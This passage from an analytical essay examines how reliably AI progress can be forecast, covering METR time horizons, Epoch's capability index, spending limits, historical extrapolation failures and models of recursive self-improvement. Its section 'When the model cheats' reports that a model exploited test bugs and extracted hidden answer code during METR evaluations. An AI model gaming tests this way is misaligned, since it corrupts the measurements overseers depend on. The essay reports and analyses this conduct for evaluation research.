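The shortage of hard tasks matters much more. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, but only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, so most of those lengths are estimates. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote about Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." An interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to show whether progress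 sped up again in early 2026.

### One index from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. It combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken every test and 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

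score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))],

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that link their tests.

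The units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale by giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, so a model at 143 isn't "10% more capable". The rate at which scores rise is more informative. Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. It found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the rise was about 16 points a year, so the best models have kept improving at the faster pace without clearly speeding up again. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on the company's internal version of the index.

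The index can also be used to check the time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, and at eight points, every seven or eight months. These figures are close to METR's doubling times for the recent and the full period. The agreement is only mild support for METR's estimates, because the benchmarks behind the index include coding tests and both organisations study many of the same models.

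### A hard test exhausted in 14 months

An index needs tests that the best models still fail, and developers' newer models are quickly passing them. In July 2025 Epoch introduced FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had been beyond every AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

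The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, with only 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can explain very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible as written, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems.

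Tier 4 was unusual mainly in how hard it looked at first. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. A saturated test shows the minimum a model can do, but not how far the model exceeds it. Tier 4 problems also have definite answers that a program can check, unlike most research questions.

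### Half the time is a low bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the alarm over Mythos Preview by pointing out that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success. He considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI, and a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure it. He also notes that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to test Mythos at a success threshold of 80% or 95%.

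Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older task set but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting those two numbers into METR's curve gives k ≈ 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes and 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds.

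That last step is illustrative and wasn't measured. METR has replied to this kind of objection. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. It expects the horizon at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but METR is conceding Marcus's point about the level. How much the level matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer who can test code automatically loses little by discarding half of the attempts, but a wrong prescription in a hospital can injure a patient.

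Marcus adds that much of the recent gain probably came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than from larger models. If so, it is a mistake to credit the whole trend to model size. The agents can still do the longer tasks, though, and the source of the gain makes no difference to the people using them.

### When the model cheats

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

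Depending on how METR scored the cheating in those runs, the model's time horizon came out at anything from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, The Decoder reports, and METR considers none of these figures reliable. The highest is 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far above the best existing models. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 using five demanding tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

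### Tidy tasks and paid work

Marcus made a more fundamental objection in his earlier article, *The latest AI scaling graph*. He praised the care with which METR built its tasks but rejected measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. One task, writing a program to match payments across time zones and currencies, takes experts almost 24 hours on average. A model that succeeds at it can't necessarily do other things that take people a day. In his later article, Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly.

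METR's announcement of the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, so human time captures something about difficulty for machines. But METR found this on software and reasoning tasks. It has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR therefore agrees with Marcus that nobody should read the software figure as a measure of general intelligence.

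Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Such a bias would distort the level of the time horizons more than their trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be worse because it would distort the trend too, and METR has the fewest human timings for the longest tasks.

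Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR itself lists ways they differ from real work. Programs score the tasks automatically, nobody has to cooperate or compete, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee observes that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well. METR tells readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it.

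OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam uses these data to estimate that the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

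These ratios probably overstate the error in METR's own work, because Naam compares the companies' figures with a projection from the index rather than with METR's chart. By his reading, the longest 80% horizon on that chart is about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. He also reports that an expert who knows a field may need as little as a tenth of the time METR's testers take, which alone could account for much of the gap.

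Naam also finds that the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This is more damaging than a constant gap, which would only delay progress in real work by a few doublings. A few months is too short to establish a trend, but if the pattern lasts, METR's doubling times will be a poor guide to how quickly AI becomes useful in research, as well as to how useful it is today.

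In November 2026, METR published new results on AI abilities that bear on AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

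According to the same article, the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful. The most likely interpretation is that models are improving at such work too, but from a much lower starting point. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

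### Computing power, algorithms and data

The trends continue only as long as developers can keep supplying the inputs that produce them. The main input is computing power, or compute. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch's researchers also estimated that year that better algorithms were halving the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of about 11 to 14 times a year in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for how well developers use it.

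Those estimates are two years old, and the one for algorithms was always rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. It also predates most of the growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers have since relied heavily on this method to train models in mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning eases a shortage of data. In 2024 Epoch's researchers expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. A model that learns from its own attempts needs less of that text, but it needs tasks where a computer can check whether it succeeded. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. This probably explains part of the lag on METR's judgement tasks.

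Data centres' electricity use has grown far more slowly than the compute used to train AI. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, that their consumption had grown about 12% a year over the previous five years, and that it would more than double by 2030. Training compute could grow much faster because chips became more efficient and AI took a rising share of data centre capacity. Once that share reaches 100%, developers need new power stations and grid connections, which take years to build.

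### How long can spending grow this fast?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Some of that money pays for things such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the growth comes from data centres. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 5% of it is about $6 trillion.

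If the spending kept growing 77% a year, it would be 725 × 1.77ⁿ billion dollars after n years. That is $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4.0 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. It would pass $6 trillion after

ln(6,000/725) / ln(1.77) ≈ 3.7 years.

The calculation assumes that world output stays constant. If output grows 5% a year in money terms, spending passes 5% of output a few weeks after the end of the fourth year instead. The world invests about a quarter of its output, including in houses and railways, so four companies would then account for around a fifth of all investment. Another four years of growth at the same rate would take their spending to about $70 trillion, more than half of what the world produces today. The growth rate must therefore fall, probably within about five years, even if AI is a great commercial success.

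Whether spending gets anywhere near that point will depend on revenue. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd suspects that Anthropic's growth will slow once it has little market share left to take from OpenAI.

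He also tracks the price of renting compute, which usually falls about 30% a year as chips improve but rose 30% in the four months before he wrote. Customers evidently wanted more AI than suppliers could run, and that demand helps justify the investment. But at higher prices each dollar buys less compute, so developers have to spend more to keep the trend going.

Sarma and colleagues regard compute and capital investment as some of the better inputs to a forecast, because investors are risking their own money on informed bets. These bets are a good reason to expect growth for the next year or two, when companies will be finishing data centres they have already started. They are much weaker support for a forecast to 2035, which depends on investments that nobody has yet decided to make.

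### Ord's slowdown and Epoch's answer

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued in a series of essays that much recent progress came from two sources that soon become expensive. One is reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of training. If it uses 1% of a developer's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *METR Time Horizons* uses similar reasoning to predict that time horizons, which had been growing about tenfold a year, will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

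Ord's second source is inference, the compute a model uses each time it answers. Models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, but the developer or customer has to pay for that reasoning each time. An improvement in training, by contrast, costs money once and benefits every user.

Epoch answers that improving efficiency keeps lowering these costs. In 2025 it found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. At such rates, a long chain of reasoning that only a laboratory can afford this year becomes an ordinary product the next. Routine work has already become cheap. In Todd's example, an AI agent can do a one-hour coding task for about $0.30, while a person would charge $30.

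Falling prices are better evidence that existing abilities will spread than that new ones will keep arriving. In a test closer to the frontier, METR compared how much people and AI agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model by the same amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. Agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. METR stresses that the estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and the test didn't include models released since the summer.

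Even if Ord is right about the slowdown, progress might not come close to stopping. If growth in training compute fell from about 4.5-fold to twofold a year while algorithms kept improving nearly threefold a year, effective compute would still grow almost sixfold a year, and each doubling would take about 50% longer than before. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute, so slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The steady rise of Epoch's index through September 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because Ord doesn't expect the slowdown until 2027.

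## How far ahead can a trend be extended?

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI has improved can still disagree by decades about when it will surpass people, because the same measurements fit curves that later diverge. Tests on dozens of older technologies suggest that simple extrapolation works fairly well for a few years, after which its errors grow quickly. It can also fail outright after years of success. In 1960, three researchers calculated that world population would become infinite in November 2026, and their formula did better than the usual demographic projections for about two decades.

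### Three curves that start alike

Most extrapolations of technology use one of three formulas for a quantity x at time t.

- Exponential: x = x₀e^(rt). The growth rate r never changes, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r.
- Logistic, also called the S-curve: x = L / [1 + e^(−r(t − M))]. L is the ceiling, and M is the midpoint, when x reaches half of L. The growth rate is r(1 − x/L), so growth slows as x approaches the ceiling.
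- Hyperbolic: x = C / (S − t), where C is a constant. The growth rate is 1/(S − t), which keeps rising, and x becomes infinite at the date S.

Well before the midpoint M, the term e^(−r(t − M)) in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so x is almost exactly Le^(−rM) × e^(rt), which is an exponential. Early data are enough to estimate r and the product Le^(−rM), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint M separately. A low ceiling with an early midpoint gives almost the same early numbers as a high ceiling with a late one.

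If a measure of AI ability follows a logistic curve and has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is only about 1% below the exponential that matches its early growth. No existing test of AI could detect a gap that small. But if the measure has been doubling every four months, it is only about 26 months from the curve's midpoint (ln 99 / ln 2 ≈ 6.6 doubling times), where the exponential forecast will be twice the true value. Even at 10% of the ceiling, 13 months before the midpoint, the gap is only 10%, which is how far a developer would fall behind the trend by releasing its model 18 days late.

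A ceiling ten times as high would delay the midpoint by only about 13 months.

Fitting an S-curve to data works once growth has begun to slow, so it can't predict when the slowdown will begin. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* fits logistic S-curves to the logarithm of the number of papers published on each of several technologies. Three of the technologies didn't fit any logistic curve, and they appear to still be in their early exponential phase.

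A hyperbola is just as hard to recognise early. If S is a hundred years away, the quantity is growing 1% a year. Ten years later, it is about half a per cent above an exponential that started at the same rate. After ninety years, the exponential has grown about 2.5-fold and the hyperbola tenfold. At a hundred years, the hyperbola becomes infinite. A forecaster needs to know what drives the growth and what could limit it to choose between the curves early on.

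### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Forecasts go wrong even when a trend continues, because progress is uneven and a few years of data give only a rough estimate of its average rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

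Each year the logarithm changes by the drift μ (the trend) plus a random shock n of typical size K. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind the trend unless a lucky year offsets it.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and assume that the cost will go on changing at that rate. In the simplest form of their model, the variance of the error (the square of its typical size) is

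K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the shocks of the next τ years. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, misjudging the trend adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

When a forecast is based on six yearly changes, its typical error is about 1.6 times one year's noise at two years ahead and 5.2 times at ten years ahead. The price of solar panels, for example, fell about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. A ten-year forecast from six changes would predict a fall of 63%. The price would probably still fall, but it could easily end up 2.2 times as high as predicted, a fall of only 20%.

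Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. From each past date, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead using only the previous six years of data, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the typical error was about 1.4 times as large as in the formula's simplest form. The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and a version of the model that includes this pattern matched the data well.

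These tests probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, but a forecaster halfway through that record would not have known which technologies to drop.

Farmer and Lafond also included an extrapolation in the paper that they had not tested. They noted that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if it kept growing at its past rate. Its share is still less than half of that. A cost can keep falling by the same percentage for a very long time, but a share cannot exceed 100%, and its growth usually slows long before it reaches that limit.

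### Does progress follow the calendar or the effort?

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Researchers have generalised his observation to other technologies as Moore's law, which states that cost falls exponentially with time. An older rule, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience. If Q is the total number of units produced so far, Wright's law is

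cost = B × Q^(−w),

where B and w are constants, so each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers excluded it from the final comparison. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict well, especially if the formula has many adjustable parts.

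The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. If Q grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds that Wright's law does only slightly better, and that the two laws' forecasts are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

This matters for AI because its inputs have also grown exponentially, so we can't tell from its record whether progress depends on time or on effort. If the growth rate of the inputs halves, a doubling time of four months will become eight if progress depends on effort, but stay at four if it depends on time. Spending can't keep growing at its present rate far into the 2030s, so anyone who extends AI trends that far at their current pace assumes either that efficiency will improve faster to compensate,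 or that effort matters less than it has seemed to.

### From 16 hours to a working year

METR's time horizons are a natural series to extend, starting from the at least 16 hours it measured for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. A person works roughly 2,000 hours in a year, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or about seven doublings. METR's three doubling times give three different dates for reaching a time horizon of one working year.

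| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 620 days | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 913 days | September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1,365 days | December 2029 |

The dates come from the same measurements and formula, but they differ by two years depending on how far back the forecaster looks. If progress sped up for good in 2024, the first date is the best estimate. The last date is better if 2024 began a run of lucky years, or a boost from methods that will soon become too expensive.

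The table also assumes that 50% success is enough. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon nearly 11 times as long at 50% success as at 80%. If that ratio stays the same, the horizon will have to double another three and a half times before AI can complete year-long tasks 80% of the time, which moves the range to between autumn 2028 and autumn 2031.

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, with yearly noise of roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If this were true of time horizons, a forecast two years ahead based on six yearly changes would typically be wrong by at least 1.2 years of progress, and by nearly two years if good years cluster. This is a rough guide at best, because they studied costs rather than time horizons, and even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved less than half as fast as METR's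 time horizons have since 2023.

A forecast of two or three years from seven years of data is still quite short by the standards of those tests, and I worry more about extending the trend to longer tasks than to later dates. Very few of METR's tasks take a person longer than 16 hours, so nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for projects that take months. A year's work may require abilities that hardly matter in a day's work, such as noticing in June that the plan from January was wrong. The trend could also speed up. AI that could do tasks of any length as reliably as people do would have an infinite horizon on this measure, so the doubling times would have to shrink as AI approached that point.

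### Infinite population by Friday the 13th

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, published his population forecast in *Science* with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster's team argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population would find better ways to feed and protect itself and would grow faster.

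They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. It matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7% and reached infinity in mid-November 2026. The stated uncertainty was five and a half years either way, so the choice of Friday 13 November, also von Foerster's birthday, was partly a joke. The team wrote that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

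The formula did surprisingly well at first. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes a recent essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the formula beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s because those repeatedly underestimated growth. Population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The formula gives 5 billion people for 1990, a little below the true figure, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. There are now about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

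Anyone watching the growth rate instead of the total could have seen the failure coming much earlier. The formula required growth to speed up from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. DeGeurin cites the demographer Joel Cohen, who dates the peak in population growth to the early 1960s, just after the article appeared. The total stayed near the curve for another thirty years because growth had been faster than the formula required before it slowed. In AI, a lengthening doubling time would likewise be a much earlier warning than a missed milestone. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend, since extending the trend will not reveal them.

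The formula assumed that a larger and more capable population would always grow faster. It left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children, although von Foerster's team knew that births could fall and even urged governments to cut the birth rate by about half. As living standards rose, couples had smaller families, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

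The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources, but population growth slowed while food was becoming more plentiful. A more cautious forecaster who added a ceiling set by the food supply would have drawn a logistic curve with roughly the right shape, but for the wrong reason, and the ceiling would have been a guess. The post also finds that with a different exponent, a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well. The stated uncertainty of five and a half years was therefore far too small, because it assumed that the formula was right.

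Von Foerster's forecast extended two thousand years of data by only 66 years, but those data didn't come from a single process. The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population growth was at first exponential, then faster, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung's article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says von Foerster's model fits the data from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century remarkably well. Birchenall calculates that someone who extended Neolithic trends from 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He concludes that von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but the team mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones.

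### Henry Adams and the price of a unit

Henry Adams's law of acceleration had a much weaker basis. Adams observed that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He then extended the law from coal to human thought, and it pointed to 2025.

He got his date by dividing history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase continued until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half, so the limit would come in 2025.

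The rule can't be a real law of history, because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years.

Adams also had no mechanism by which coal production could determine how fast people think. He had no reason to expect even coal production to stay on the trend. If output had kept doubling every ten years after 1900, it would have risen nearly 6,000-fold by 2025. It rose a little more than tenfold, as engineers learned to get more work out of each tonne and customers turned to oil and gas. Coal output gave Adams no reason to expect AI to improve quickly around 2025, so the fact that it did doesn't vindicate him.

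### Moore's law and the next technology in line

Other exponential trends have lasted for decades, as computer chips show. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is more than 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by nearly 40% a year for almost four decades.

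Unlike Adams and von Foerster, Moore had a mechanism with plenty of room left. Smaller transistors were cheaper, faster and used less power, so each improvement helped to pay for the next, and the transistors of the 1960s were enormous compared with atoms. Even so, he got the rate wrong at first. In 1965 he expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Over fifty years, doubling every year produces 33 million times as much growth as doubling every two years.

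Some benefits of the doubling also ended before the doubling did. In the mid-2000s, processors stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another because faster chips produced too much heat. Designers switched to chips that do many calculations at once, which happened to suit AI very well.

Ray Kurzweil would see this as an example of his rule that new technologies take over as old ones level off. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. If Kurzweil is right, one method nearing its limits is not a good reason to predict a general slowdown.

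The history of computing supports him. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. The studies that Farmer and Lafond cite found that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

But a succession of S-curves produces steady exponential growth only if each new technology arrives on schedule. Suppose each one raises the ceiling tenfold and arrives ten years after the last. Three new technologies then bring a thousandfold improvement in thirty years. If the first wait is ten years but each later wait is 50% longer than the one before, the same improvement takes more than 47 years, and growth keeps slowing. Kurzweil's argument therefore assumes that inventors will keep making breakthroughs on schedule, instead of assuming that one trend will continue.

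The wait for a successor technology can be long, as it was in electricity generation. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal has had no long-term trend for 150 years. When the first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, most people expected nuclear power to succeed coal, but it became two or three times as expensive. Solar panels arrived at about the same time, at $256 a watt, and took more than half a century to become competitive, after their price had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000.

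Subsonic jets have had no lasting successor in passenger flight. They replaced propeller planes on long routes around 1960. The supersonic Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew about twice as fast, but it retired in 2003, largely because it was expensive to run. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the early 1960s. Engineers knew how to build a faster aircraft, but too few passengers would pay to fly on one. Kurzweil's examples come mostly from fields such as computing, where customers kept paying for improvement, and people naturally remember the cases in which a new technology did replace the old one.

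AI has already gone through something like a succession of methods, from ever larger training runs on human-written text to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This is a reason to doubt predictions that progress will halt permanently because one of these methods is becoming too expensive. But anyone who extends the trend to 2040 on Kurzweil's grounds is relying on several methods that nobody has invented yet, and needs a reason to think each will arrive before the previous one stops producing gains.

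## Will AI that does AI research improve itself without limit?

Somebody has to invent each new method in Kurzweil's succession, and AI may soon do much of the inventing. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Some researchers now take seriously the possibility of superintelligence within a year or two. Whether the feedback is strong enough for that depends on how quickly useful ideas become harder to find, and on how much researchers can achieve without more computers for testing ideas. Published estimates of both are too rough to tell.

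### Good's argument and what it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

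"Unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply that each machine could design a better successor, but not how much better it would be or how long the design would take. If each design took twice as long as the last and brought the same improvement, progress would slow almost to a standstill, even though each machine was more intelligent than its designer. Chalmers tries to fill this gap with his proportionality thesis. Economists approach it by measuring how much progress a given amount of research has produced in the past.

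Their version also doesn't require a machine that surpasses everyone. AI that speeds up part of a human team's work already helps produce its successor, so the feedback can start weak and grow stronger.

### When ideas get harder to find

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed set of chips. Its growth rate g depends on the research input R and on how far the software has already come:

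g ∝ R^λ × S^(−β).

The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the rate of progress, but λ is probably lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers usually make the easy improvements first, so the better the software is, the more work the next improvement takes.

When people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does it, better software also supplies more research input, because the same chips can run more AI workers or better ones. In the simplest case R rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes

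g ∝ S^(λ−β).

Suppose λ − β is 0.2. Each time S doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, so in this model the software becomes infinitely good in less than four years. This is the same kind of hyperbolic growth that von Foerster's team saw in population.

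If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit. Software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. A thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would take ten years in this case and just under three years when λ − β is 0.2.

AI can't literally improve itself without limit, and nobody expects it to. Any task must require some minimum amount of computation, and as developers approach that minimum, β has to rise until growth slows. People disagree about whether progress will accelerate before it reaches the limit, and about how far away the limit is. An acceleration that lasted three doublings would make software eight times as efficient, which would matter commercially but might not produce anything like superintelligence.

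### Estimates on both sides of the line

Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above one. Researchers can estimate this ratio from history. Under the formula, when research input and software both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. This is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated about 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). If λ is 1, these ratios make λ − β about −0.2 and 0.2, the two cases above. Reasonable readings of the record are therefore consistent with either an acceleration or a slowdown.

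Thorstad thinks the record suggests that progress will slow. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion underestimate how quickly ideas become harder to find. His best example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

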